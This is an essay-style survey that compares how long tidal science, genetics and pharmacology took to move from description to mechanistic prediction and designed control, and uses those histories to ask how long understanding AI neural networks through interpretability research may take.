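# How long black-box sciences took to become predictive, and what that says about understanding AI

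## What does it mean for a black-box science to become predictive?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are in wide use, but the people who build them cannot explain in detail how they arrive at their outputs. Most are neural networks, large mathematical functions that a computer adjusts by training on examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of these networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what the systems can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. The survey warns that the gap may widen as the systems grow. How long the gap will last matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system for something important, and people who try to estimate this often look to the history of other sciences.

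Appeals to history usually cite a few inventions. When the AI researcher Ali Rahimi likened machine learning to alchemy in 2017, Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, replied that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them: the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also cite the steam engine and the aeroplane in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They add that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, and they expect a theory of how networks learn to settle their own list of open questions within the next decade. A critic named Gilbert objected in VentureBeat that the older engineering was based on natural science, whereas deep learning took its inspiration from a metaphor about the brain.

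Even if LeCun has the order of events right, the order doesn't show how long each theory took to follow its invention. The list also includes only inventions for which a theory eventually arrived. A forecast needs a definition of when a theory has arrived, and a way to learn from the cases that took longer than anyone hoped.

### Four milestones

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings nobody understands. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition, which covers any device, computation or process. For example, a patient who takes a drug and recovers is a black box to a doctor who does not know how the drug works.

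The study of a black box can pass four milestones. Description means finding reliable, repeatable regularities whose cause is unknown. Statistical prediction means correctly forecasting new cases from past patterns without knowing the mechanism. Mechanistic prediction means correctly forecasting untried cases or interventions from known parts and how they interact. Designed control means using the mechanism to devise an intervention that works in practice.

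Statistical and mechanistic prediction differ in the kind of knowledge behind the forecast rather than in accuracy. The AI system AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy, but Kaiser and colleagues point out that it cannot directly contribute a theory of how proteins fold. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a mechanistic explanation in medicine, physics and neuroscience as one that identifies the parts of a system and the causal relations through which they together produce its behaviour. Someone with such an explanation can predict what will happen when a part changes, while someone who knows only the past pattern has to assume that the change does not matter.

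Ocean tides show how loosely the milestones follow one another. People used the tides long before the earliest surviving descriptions of them. Woodworth (2023), in *Tidal science before and after Newton*, mentions a wet dock, a basin that keeps ships afloat while the water outside falls, at Lothal in the Indus Valley in the third millennium BCE. Around 325 BCE the Greek voyager Pytheas observed two high tides in each lunar day and a range that varied with the phases of the Moon. In 725 the English monk Bede noted that the sea rises and falls 684 times in twelve lunar months; it would do so 708 times if the tides kept time with the Sun. He also noted that the tide follows the Moon with a delay specific to each place.

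Forecasts followed, including a table for London Bridge in a thirteenth-century manuscript of the monk John of Wallingford. The table put high water at 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon crosses the meridian at new and full moon, and 48 minutes later on each following day. Woodworth notes that it came from a rule of thumb, not measurements, but later authors improved on the rule. Henry Philips added a correction that varied by up to 45 minutes over a 15-day cycle, and John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, used measurements from 1661 and 1682 to produce tables of London tides for 1683 to 1688.

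None of these people had a correct mechanism, and the most famous one proposed, Galileo's, predicted the tides less accurately than their tables did. Galileo held that the Earth's rotation and its motion round the Sun together made the oceans slosh like water in a barge. His theory implied one high tide per solar day, but sailors had known since antiquity that most places have two per lunar day. Isaac Newton supplied the correct mechanism in 1687 with his theory of gravity, which explained the monthly cycle of large and small tides and even the unusual once-a-day tides of the South China Sea.

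Newton's theory did not by itself tell a Liverpool captain when to sail. In 1740 Daniel Bernoulli combined the pull of the Sun and the Moon into one formula for the height of an idealised tide at any place:

height = h(cos²θₛ − 1/3) + H(cos²θₘ − 1/3)

Here h and H are the sizes of the solar and lunar tides, and θₛ and θₘ are the angles, measured at the Earth's centre, between the place and the Sun or Moon. Real coastlines distort this ideal, so a working table also needed local measurements to set the average range, the delay after new moon and the relative weight of Sun and Moon. Richard and George Holden made such a table for Liverpool soon after 1767, using four years of readings by the port's dockmaster, and the family kept the method secret. Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, thought the Liverpool tables came from a long series of observations, but Woodworth later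 showed that the method was a version of Bernoulli's. Even a well-informed historian could not tell from good forecasts alone whether they relied on a theory of the tides or on a long record of past ones.

Forecasters kept fitting patterns to tide records even after they knew what causes tides. NOAA's *History of Tidal Analysis and Prediction* traces present-day practice to harmonic analysis, a method William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, devised about 1867. The method breaks the recorded tide at a port into regular waves and extends them forward to predict later tides. It takes the waves' periods from astronomy and their sizes from the port's own record.

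Control came before explanation at Lothal, but it was not designed control in the sense above, because nobody there used a theory of gravity to design the dock. That distinction matters for AI, where trial and error already gives engineers a good deal of practical control. Mechanistic prediction can also come before description, as when general relativity implied gravitational waves long before any instrument could detect them.

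### Judging a schedule from the record

One way to estimate when a field will reach a milestone is to list the remaining problems and guess how long each will take. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the "internal approach". It relies on singular information, meaning facts about the case at hand. The "external approach" starts from distributional information, the record of how similar cases turned out. To predict how long a building will take to construct, a forecaster using the internal approach considers the site, crew and materials, while one using the external approach considers how long such buildings usually take.

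Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely far too heavily on the details of the case at hand. In planning, this leads to the planning fallacy, in which people consistently underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they remember earlier projects running late. Part of the reason is that many small chances of delay combine into a large one. A building finishes on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery and no freak weather. Suppose ten such mishaps are possible, each independent and each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A planner who considers them one at a time will find each unlikely and expect no delay. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a margin for slippage seldom fixes this, because the adjusted date stays too close to the original guess.

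The record of past cases already includes the mishaps, even those nobody would have thought to list. *Planning Fallacy* describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they could have made a better forecast from their own experience.

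Reference class forecasting turns this observation into a method. A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to forecast it. The forecaster chooses the class, finds the spread of outcomes within it, and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. The adjustment should be small if such details have been little help in predicting past outcomes. If expert impressions have had no relation to outcomes, the best forecast is the class average, however impressive the new case looks. The method spread from psychology into planning. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that by 2005 the American Planning Association was encouraging its use alongside traditional methods.

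Kahneman and Tversky wrote that distributional information protects against completely unrealistic predictions but does not guarantee accurate ones, and that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure. One of their examples of a problem with almost no usable record was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. The date when people will understand AI looks more like that than like a student essay, so the choice of reference class is open to dispute. One remedy they suggested was to predict a different quantity. The costs of development projects in different technologies are hard to compare, for example, but their percentage overruns are comparable. Similarly, understanding heredity and understanding a neural network have little in common as goals, but the number of years from description to mechanistic prediction is at least the same kind of quantity in both.

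### What the builders of a neural network leave undesigned

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Text or an image enters as numbers, which pass through layers of simple units called neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the output, for example a probability for each word that might come next.

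In ordinary software a programmer writes each step. The builders of a neural network instead choose the arrangement of the layers, the training data, a measure of error and a rule for changing the weights. A basic version of the rule is:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The symbol θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, and η for the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times, each time changing the weights slightly to reduce the error. People write the rule, and repeating it produces the weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, where a gardener controls the water, the light and the trellis but not the exact shape of the branches.

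Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a neural network, and that the obstacle to understanding it is complexity rather than opacity. Anyone with access can open this black box, but it contains billions of numbers with no labels.

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern of activity inside a network that represents a recognisable concept. Researchers first hoped to find features in single neurons, and in networks that classify images they sometimes did. Amodei describes a car detector that responded to wheel detectors in an earlier layer. In language models, however, most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than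 it has neurons by storing unrelated features in overlapping sets of neurons. To separate them, researchers use tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activity using only a few features at a time.

Features that act on one another form a circuit. Amodei reports that when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas triggers a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. Researchers can also alter features directly. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

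Noticing that a pattern of activity appears whenever Texas comes up counts as description under the milestones. Correctly predicting what the model would answer if another state's feature replaced the Texas one would be a mechanistic prediction, on a very small scale. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field shares with neuroscience the problem of getting from such observations to a sound claim about mechanism. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), many researchers still call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the history of science for a field without agreed foundations.

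### Comparisons without dates

In the 2025 Asimov Press essay *What Makes a Mature Science*, the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold argue that a science matures when it describes its subject in terms of entities, properties and rules. By that test, chemistry is mature, biology is partway there and psychology has barely begun. A real model has consequences that its maker did not foresee. Their example is a computer game whose developer wrote separate rules for spilled alcohol, dirty paws and cats licking themselves clean, and then received reports of cats dying drunk in taverns. Naming a hidden entity is not enough. Philo of Byzantium explained combustion by atoms of fire in the third century BCE, but nothing further followed from the idea.

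The essay is useful for judging whether a claimed mechanism is one, but a list of parts helps only at a scale at which people can reason with it. Applied literally to neural networks, the essay's test gives a strange result, because people already knew the entities (units and weights), their properties (numerical values) and the rules (the arithmetic and the training step) when they built the first one, yet behaviour remained hard to predict.

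Thomas Dooms takes up that question of scale in an undated post, *Neural networks and the human body*, which compares interpretability with medicine. Dooms observes that membranes neatly separate organs, while the layers of a network do not divide its work in any obvious way. The post also discusses humourism, the ancient theory that health depends on a balance of four fluids, which survived for centuries because it seemed reasonable and few people tested it. Dooms suspects that some popular ways of explaining networks survive for the same reason, particularly heatmaps that highlight the part of an image a network relies on.

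This is a sensible warning about method but weak evidence about AI's future, and Dooms, who disclaims any knowledge of medicine, does not offer it as such evidence. Dooms chose mistakes from medical history that resembled ones already noticed in machine learning, so the resemblance is not independent support. Neither the post nor the Asimov Press essay measures how long anything took. Some evidence also suggests that familiar analogies make poor forecasts. According to *The outside view*, Lovallo and colleagues found in 2012 that in private equity decisions, a forecast from a broad class of cases did better than one from a few analogies the decision maker happened to know.

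### Starting and stopping the clock

Dating this history is also difficult, as research on medical progress shows. People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that they could compare. Three studies had estimated 17 years, but each measured a different part of the process. One of them added up the results of other studies, each covering a single stage.

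The choice of endpoints can change the answer severalfold. Two of the studies in the review measured how long drugs take, but from different starting points. One measured from first clinical testing to marketing approval and found 8.2 years. The other started from the scientific research that made a drug possible and found an average of 28 years to market, with a range from 11 to 67.

The tides give an even wider spread. About 2,000 years passed between Pytheas and Newton, at least 440 between the London Bridge table and Newton, and about 80 between Newton and the Holdens' table for Liverpool. A historical waiting time therefore means little unless its author names the events that begin and end it, and two fields are comparable only if those events mark the same milestones. A field that has not yet reached the final milestone still belongs in the record, with the years it has run so far,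 as what statisticians call a censored case. Counting only the fields that finished would make the usual wait look shorter than it is.

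## How long did genetics take?

Genetics has clearer dates than tidal science. Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, presented his experiments on peas in 1865 and published them in 1866. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin, the first medicine made by genetic engineering. The field passed all four milestones in the 116 years between Mendel's paper and that approval. These dates can mislead, though, because even after researchers understood heredity in general and had found the cause of a particular inherited disease, they often needed decades more to treat it.

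### Forecasts without a mechanism

Farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without a reliable rule for what a given cross would produce. Mendel found one by crossing peas and counting the offspring. When he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds. When he let those offspring fertilise themselves, the wrinkled form came back in about a quarter of the next generation. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel proposed that each plant carries two "factors" for a trait and passes on one at random, and that the round factor masks the wrinkled one. If a plant with one factor of each kind fertilises itself, the chance that an offspring gets two wrinkled factors is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

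The ratio alone is a description, but the rule also made predictions. For example, it implies that crossing a mixed plant with a wrinkled one will produce round and wrinkled seeds in equal numbers. Mendel did not know what a factor consisted of or how it made a pea wrinkle, so these predictions are closer to statistical than to mechanistic prediction, though the boundary is not sharp because the factors turned out to be real parts of the plant. Few biologists paid attention until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results. Counting from that year makes the total 34 years shorter.

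In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, a student at Columbia University, published the first map of genes on a chromosome, using fruit flies. Genes on the same chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, but matching chromosomes sometimes swap segments when a parent makes eggs or sperm. The farther apart two genes lie, the more often a swap separates them, so Sturtevant measured distance by how often genes separated. If genes A and B separate in 5 per cent of offspring, genes B and C separate in 10 per cent, and B lies in the middle, then A and C should separate in slightly less than 15 per cent, because a swap on each side of B leaves A and C together. Geneticists made forecasts like this for three decades before they knew what genes are made of.

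Animal and plant breeders didn't need to identify genes at all. Their standard forecast, which Jay Lush popularised in the 1930s, is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the whole population's. The response, R, is how far their offspring's average exceeds the original population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add together. Suppose a flock of sheep averages 100 units of wool and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 110. If the heritability is 0.3, the response is h²S = 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the offspring should average 103. The other seven units of the parents' advantage came from things they do not reliably pass on, such as better pasture, luck or a fortunate combination of genes.

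A breeder estimates heritability from how closely relatives resemble one another, or from the results of an earlier round of selection. The estimate holds for one population in one environment, so it may need revising after a change of feed or many generations of breeding. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many Mendelian factors, each with a small effect, would produce the smooth variation that breeders measured. This explained why Mendelian forecasts and breeders' forecasts were compatible, but it did not identify any genes. Breeders could use the breeder's equation to forecast the next generation's average for a trait, but not the effect of altering a particular gene.

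### From DNA to insulin

Biologists next learned what genes are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that purified DNA from a dangerous strain of pneumonia bacteria could make a harmless strain dangerous, and that the change passed to later generations. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, two strands whose chemical letters pair in a fixed way, so that each strand can serve as a template for the other. The structure suggested how cells copy genes, but it did not yet allow anyone to work out from a gene which protein a cell would make.

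Deciphering the genetic code filled this gap. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract an artificial strand of RNA, the chemical copy of a gene that cells use to build proteins. The strand repeated a single letter, and the extract produced a chain that repeated a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins. By 1966 researchers had worked out the meaning of all 64 three-letter combinations. Of these, 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a chain. Anyone who knew a gene's sequence could now work out its protein and predict how changing a letter would alter it. Mechanistic prediction in genetics therefore dates from about 1966, a century after Mendel's paper and 53 years after Sturtevant's map.

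Designed control took another 16 years. Doctors had treated diabetes with insulin from animal pancreases since 1922, and chemists had worked out its amino acid sequence in the 1950s. In 1978 researchers at the company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital used the genetic code in reverse to write DNA for the two chains of human insulin, and put it into bacteria, which made the protein. Biologists had still lacked tools for cutting and joining DNA in 1966, and developed them in the early 1970s. Insulin was also an easy target, because the bacteria only had to make a known protein in a tank. Correcting the effects of a faulty gene inside a person proved much harder.

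### Sickle cell disease

James Herrick described sickle cell disease in 1910, in a report on a patient with oddly shaped red blood cells. In 1949 Linus Pauling and three colleagues traced the disease to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Patients' haemoglobin had a more positive electric charge than healthy people's, and people with only one altered copy of the gene had both kinds. In 1957 Vernon Ingram found that the two kinds differed by a single amino acid. When oxygen runs low, the altered molecules join into long chains that bend the red cells, and the bent cells block blood vessels.

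By 1957 researchers had found the genetic cause of sickle-cell disease. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Programmable gene editing with CRISPR/Cas systems has finally arrived at the clinic* (2024), this was the first time scientists had identified a specific disease-causing genetic change that editing could in principle reverse. They had no way to edit it. They had another lead, which the biotechnology magazine GEN traces to the paediatrician Janet Watson. In 1948 she inferred that newborns with the disease have less sickling because they still have fetal haemoglobin, which the body makes before birth and then largely replaces. Restarting its production could bypass the mutation, but nobody knew what switched it off.

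Researchers did not find the target until 2008. According to Harvard Medical School, Stuart Orkin's work on restarting fetal haemoglobin had stalled until genome-wide association studies became available. These studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that tend to accompany a trait. They pointed to a gene called BCL11A, and Orkin, Vijay Sankaran and colleagues showed that it suppresses fetal haemoglobin. In 2011 Orkin's group cured mice with the disease by removing BCL11A from their developing red blood cells. In 2013 Daniel Bauer, in the same laboratory, found a short stretch of DNA that keeps the gene active. The treatment was designed from a mechanism, but researchers found its target through a purely statistical search.

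The treatment, Casgevy, uses a tool that came from other research. CRISPR-Cas9 cuts DNA at a sequence the researcher chooses, and biologists turned it into an editing method in 2012. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, use CRISPR to disable the stretch of DNA that keeps BCL11A active, destroy the unedited cells that remain in the body and return the edited ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy on 8 December 2023. Washington University in St. Louis reports that none of the 30 patients who had completed a year of follow-up had gone to hospital after treatment, although some had previously gone several times a year. Casgevy leaves the mutation itself in place, because CRISPR is much better at disabling DNA than at replacing it with a corrected sequence.

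Casgevy came 74 years after Pauling's discovery, 66 years after Ingram's, and 15 years after the BCL11A finding. Most of the delay therefore fell between learning the cause and finding a target for treatment. A drug aimed at the mechanism could still fail. Oxbryta, a pill that stops the altered haemoglobin from joining into chains, won US approval in 2019, but Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 because of deaths and pain crises among patients. Doctors were already using hydroxyurea, an old cancer drug that raises fetal haemoglobin, well before the BCL11A finding.

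Ending the count at approval also leaves out the time it takes to reach patients. Casgevy had a list price of $2.2 million and requires a well-equipped hospital. David Altshuler of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who oversaw its development, told Harvard Medical School that reaching as many patients as possible would take another 5 to 10 years.

### Cystic fibrosis

For cystic fibrosis, researchers found the cause later but a treatment sooner. The pathologist Dorothy Andersen named the disease in 1938, and in 1983 Paul Quinton found that patients' sweat ducts let too little chloride through. In 1989 Francis Collins, Lap-Chee Tsui and colleagues found the gene, CFTR, but did not know what its protein did. The physician-scientist Welsh (2024) recalls that most researchers assumed from the protein's family that it pumped some substance and affected chloride only indirectly. By 1991 Welsh's laboratory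 had shown that the protein is itself a channel through which chloride flows.

Once researchers knew the cause and the target, they tried to deliver a working gene to the airways. Within five years of the gene's discovery they had shown that this was possible in people, but too inefficient to use as a treatment. The alternative was to repair the faulty protein with a drug, and the right drug depended on the fault. Researchers have found more than 700 mutations that disrupt CFTR and group them into six classes. With the mutation G551D, for example, the channel reaches the cell surface but opens too rarely. With F508del, which makes up about 85 per cent of the mutations in the United States, the protein folds wrongly and does not reach the surface. When Welsh's laboratory cooled cells that carried F508del, some of the protein reached the surface and worked, which suggested that a chemical might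 have the same effect.

Nobody could work out from the protein which chemical to use. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation invested $30 million in the company Aurora Biosciences in 2000, and Vertex bought the company a year later (Singer and Budinger, 2025, *Welsh, González, and Negulescu share Lasker Award*). Its scientists screened large collections of compounds for any that improved the faulty channel. The first success was ivacaftor, which makes the G551D channel open more. The FDA approved it in 2012, 23 years after the gene was discovered. Only about 1 in 20 patients have a mutation that ivacaftor can correct by itself. Trikafta, which combines ivacaftor with two drugs that help the F508del protein fold, followed in 2019, 30 years after the gene was discovered. According to Welsh, lung transplants for the sickest patients fell by nearly 80 per cent within two years.

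Cystic fibrosis is only a partial case of designed control, because researchers knew from the mechanism what a useful drug would have to do but found the molecules by trial and error. They also used the mechanism to predict which other patients would benefit. They tested the drugs on cells with rare mutations, including some too rare for a conventional trial.

### Huntington's disease

An international group of researchers found the gene for Huntington's disease in 1993, four years after CFTR. Extra repeats of the DNA sequence CAG in the huntingtin gene cause the disease, which gradually destroys brain cells. People with 40 or more repeats will develop it if they live long enough, so a blood test can predict it decades ahead. Few medical predictions are this reliable. Knowing the cause has not yet led to an approved treatment that slows the disease, although drugs can reduce the involuntary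 movements.

Part of the mechanism is still unknown. *AMT-130 at Four Years*, an article from the research news site HDBuzz, describes the enlarged huntingtin protein as "widely believed to be toxic" to neurons. Most efforts to treat the cause aim to lower the amount of the protein, which requires getting a drug into the brain. In 2021 Roche stopped dosing in a large trial of one such drug, tominersen, after an independent committee weighed its benefits and risks. Patients decline slowly and at different rates, so researchers need long trials to tell whether a drug works.

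The most advanced candidate treatment for Huntington's disease is AMT-130, a gene therapy from uniQure. Surgeons inject a harmless virus into the brain to deliver genetic material that blocks production of both normal and enlarged huntingtin. After four years, the 12 patients followed on the high dose appeared to decline 44 per cent more slowly than similar people in a separate observational study. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison group had not had the surgery. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, the FDA accepted the application for review in November 2026 and has until 1 May 2027 to decide. A confirmatory trial with about 200 people is still to come.

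Huntington's disease was therefore still an unfinished case in 2026, 33 years after scientists found the gene, which is already longer than cystic fibrosis took to get from gene to Trikafta. Nobody could have predicted this in 1993 from the date of the discovery or the simplicity of the mutation. Such cases are common, since scientists know thousands of disease-causing variants and have no treatment designed from the cause for most of them.

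### Traits that depend on many genes

Each of the three diseases results from faults in a single gene. Heart disease, diabetes and height depend on many variants, most with small effects, and on the environment. Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, notes that variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes account for most of the heritability of common diseases. Most of these variants are thought to act by changing when, where and how strongly cells use a gene. A geneticist can use the genetic code to work out how a mutation changes a protein, but has no similar table for how a mutation changes a gene's activity in the liver.

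For these traits, forecasts are still statistical, as they were with the breeder's equation. Association studies find variants that accompany a disease, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the variant a study finds may only lie close to the one that contributes to the disease. Even single-gene disorders are only partly understood. Brandes reports that only about half of patients with rare genetic disorders get a clear molecular diagnosis, because doctors often cannot tell which of a patient's mutations is harmful.

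### Does AlphaGenome count as mechanistic prediction?

Researchers now use neural networks to make predictions that they cannot make from the genetic code alone. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of laboratory measurements along them. For human DNA, the model makes 5,930 sets of predictions, including gene activity, which proteins attach to the DNA, and how cells cut and rejoin RNA. To predict a mutation's effect, a researcher runs the model on the DNA with and without the mutation and compares the results.

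AlphaGenome beat the best outside models in 22 of 24 tests on stretches of DNA not seen in training, and matched or beat them in 25 of 26 tests on the effects of mutations. One of the mutation tests was to predict whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. When the confidence threshold was set so that 90 per cent of predictions were right, AlphaGenome predicted the direction for only 41 per cent of the variants, though this was more than double the 19 per cent for Borzoi, an earlier model.

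It is also less accurate about differences between cell types. *BEND 2.0* (2026), a set of tests for DNA models, compared the model's forecasts with measurements of the same mutations in a line of liver cells and a line of blood cells. The correlation was 0.532 for a mutation's average effect and 0.398 for the difference between the two cell types. Treatments often depend on that difference. For instance, because other cells need the gene BCL11A, Casgevy cuts a stretch of DNA that boosts it mainly in developing red blood cells.

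High scores can also come from an easy test. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) examined leading models that predict which variants cause disease, and found that the models' scores were inflated because harmful variants are more common in some parts of the genome than in others. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless variants, and 90 of the harmful ones but only 10 of the harmless ones lie at splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin RNA. A model that ranks every splice-site variant as more dangerous than every other variant, and otherwise guesses, will rank a random harmful variant above a random harmless one 90 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9, plus half of the 18 per cent of pairs in which both variants lie at splice sites or both lie elsewhere). Among splice-site variants alone, it would do no better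 than chance.

The finding does not apply directly to AlphaGenome, because most of its tests concern molecular effects rather than disease. When Avsec and colleagues tested it on variants from a clinical database, they reported separate scores for different kinds of variant, which avoids part of the problem. The finding applies more to overall scores, such as the 0.997 out of 1 that *EVEE* reports for telling harmful from harmless single-letter changes. Without a breakdown by type of variant, we can't tell from that score how well the model predicts the effects of individual mutations.

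AlphaGenome arguably counts as mechanistic prediction. It forecasts the effects of mutations that nobody has tested, which should not be possible by only extrapolating a past pattern. Its forecasts can also lead researchers to a mechanism. Avsec and colleagues looked at a mutation that switches on TAL1, a gene involved in leukaemia, and changed the surrounding DNA letters one at a time inside the model. The predicted effect depended on a new attachment site for the protein MYB, which laboratory work had already identified, and on a second site nearby whose role nobody knows.

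But mechanistic prediction, as defined earlier, requires a forecast derived from known parts and how they interact, while AlphaGenome's forecasts come from weights that training adjusted to fit measurements. The difference matters most when a researcher must decide whether to trust a new forecast. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that models of this kind, trained mainly on natural DNA, tend to learn coarse statistical associations. Accurate forecasts for unseen natural DNA therefore do not guarantee accurate forecasts for new mutations or engineered sequences. The same weakness affects experiments run on the model, in which a researcher deletes a site to see whether the predicted effect depends on it, or inserts the site into random DNA to see whether it is enough to produce the effect. The results are only as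 reliable as the model's forecasts for such unusual sequences.

Avsec and colleagues list similar limits. AlphaGenome has trouble with DNA that controls a gene from more than 100,000 letters away, and they had not yet tested it on the genomes of individual people, which such models are known to handle poorly. They also say it is of limited use for many-gene traits, because those traits depend on development, environment and other processes beyond the DNA sequence. If a laboratory confirmed what the unexplained site near TAL1 does, geneticists would understand part of the mechanism and could use that knowledge without the model. Until they understand enough of the mechanism to forecast gene activity from it, AlphaGenome belongs with statistical prediction, and many-gene traits remain an unfinished case, 108 years after Fisher's paper.

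## How long did pharmacology take?

Pharmacology, the study of how drugs act on the body, is harder to date than genetics, because people can find a useful drug without knowing how it works. Doctors gave opium for pain for thousands of years before anyone identified the brain proteins it acts on. Researchers can measure the time from a known mechanism to a treatment only for drugs found through that mechanism, and they disagree about how many of those there are.

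### Two routes to a drug

In phenotypic screening, researchers try many compounds on cells, tissues or animals and look for a useful effect on a phenotype, which is an observable trait such as a bacterium's survival or a rat's blood pressure. They need a good test for the effect but no theory of its cause. In target-based discovery, they start with a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that they believe contributes to the disease. They then look for a compound that changes what the target does.

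A target-based project can succeed in the laboratory and still fail, because the compound may hit its target without helping patients. *Target-based drug discovery* (2005) describes the approach as very effective once researchers have validated a target, which means showing that acting on it treats the disease. But validation is complicated and uncertain.

Even after choosing a target, researchers may still find a drug by trial and error. In screening, they make the target protein in bulk and test a large collection of compounds against it. According to *AI approaches for the discovery and validation of drug targets*, most large drug companies had collections of one to two million small molecules by the mid-2000s. Alternatively, researchers can work out from the target what kind of molecule should fit it. Only this second method is designed control in the full sense. The cystic fibrosis drugs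 came from screening, as do many other drugs with a known target.

### Captopril

Captopril, a pill for high blood pressure, is one of the clearest cases of a drug that chemists designed on paper. Its history goes back to 1898, when the physiologists Robert Tigerstedt and Per Bergman reported that kidney extracts raised the blood pressure of rabbits. They named the active substance renin. By the mid-1950s biochemists knew that renin cuts a large protein in the blood to release angiotensin I, a chain of ten amino acids that does little by itself. Another enzyme, angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE), removes the last two amino acids, and the remaining eight form angiotensin II, which narrows the blood vessels.

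In *Design of angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors* (1999), David Cushman and Miguel Ondetti describe how they designed captopril as chemists at the drug company Squibb. They date the identification of angiotensin converting enzyme (ACE) to 1954 and recall that in the late 1960s most medical experts still doubted that the renin-angiotensin system mattered in human high blood pressure.

Snake venom helped settle the matter. In the late 1960s John Vane's laboratory in London found that the venom of a Brazilian pit viper blocks ACE. Cushman and Ondetti isolated the short chains of amino acids responsible and made one of them, teprotide, in quantity. When doctors injected it into patients with high blood pressure, their blood pressure fell. But teprotide was too large for the gut to absorb, so it could not be made into a pill. Squibb's scientists also tested thousands of chemicals the company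 had made for other purposes. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Cushman, David*, a page about the two men's 1999 medical research award, none of them blocked ACE, and Squibb ended the project.

On 13 March 1974 Cushman and Ondetti discussed a paper describing a small molecule that blocked carboxypeptidase A. This digestive enzyme, one of very few proteins whose structure was then known, uses a zinc atom to cut one amino acid off the end of a chain. They already suspected that ACE worked in much the same way, because chemicals that bind metal atoms stopped it and adding zinc restarted it. They reasoned that one end of the small molecule bound carboxypeptidase A's zinc while the rest sat where the severed amino acid would normally be. Since ACE cuts off two amino acids, a similar molecule about one amino acid longer ought to block it. For its far end they chose proline, the last amino acid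 in the venom peptide.

The first compound was weak, but it blocked ACE and not other enzymes. Cushman and Ondetti then proposed five points of contact between the drug and the enzyme, and tested them by making versions that lacked one chemical group or another. The tests supported these mechanistic predictions. Replacing the group that bound the enzyme's zinc with one containing sulphur, which binds zinc more tightly, made the compound 1,000 times as potent. The result was captopril, which had taken about 60 compounds and a year and a half. The FDA approved it in 1981, seven years after the idea and 27 years after the identification of ACE. *Advances in the structural basis for angiotensin-1 converting enzyme (ACE) inhibitors* reports that 17 ACE blockers are now in clinical use.

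Nobody knew the structure of ACE when Cushman and Ondetti designed captopril. Crystallographers determined it in 2003, and it looked little like that of carboxypeptidase A, although it did have the zinc atom. The design worked because it depended only on the few features that the two enzymes share. Chemists can evidently design a working drug from a model of the mechanism that is incomplete and partly wrong, as long as the model is right about the parts the drug acts on.

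The 27 years are not quite comparable with the waits for inherited diseases, because they start from the discovery of a drug target rather than the cause of the disease. Most people with high blood pressure have no single identifiable fault like the sickle-cell mutation, and captopril blocks one step in a system that raises everyone's blood pressure.

### Imatinib

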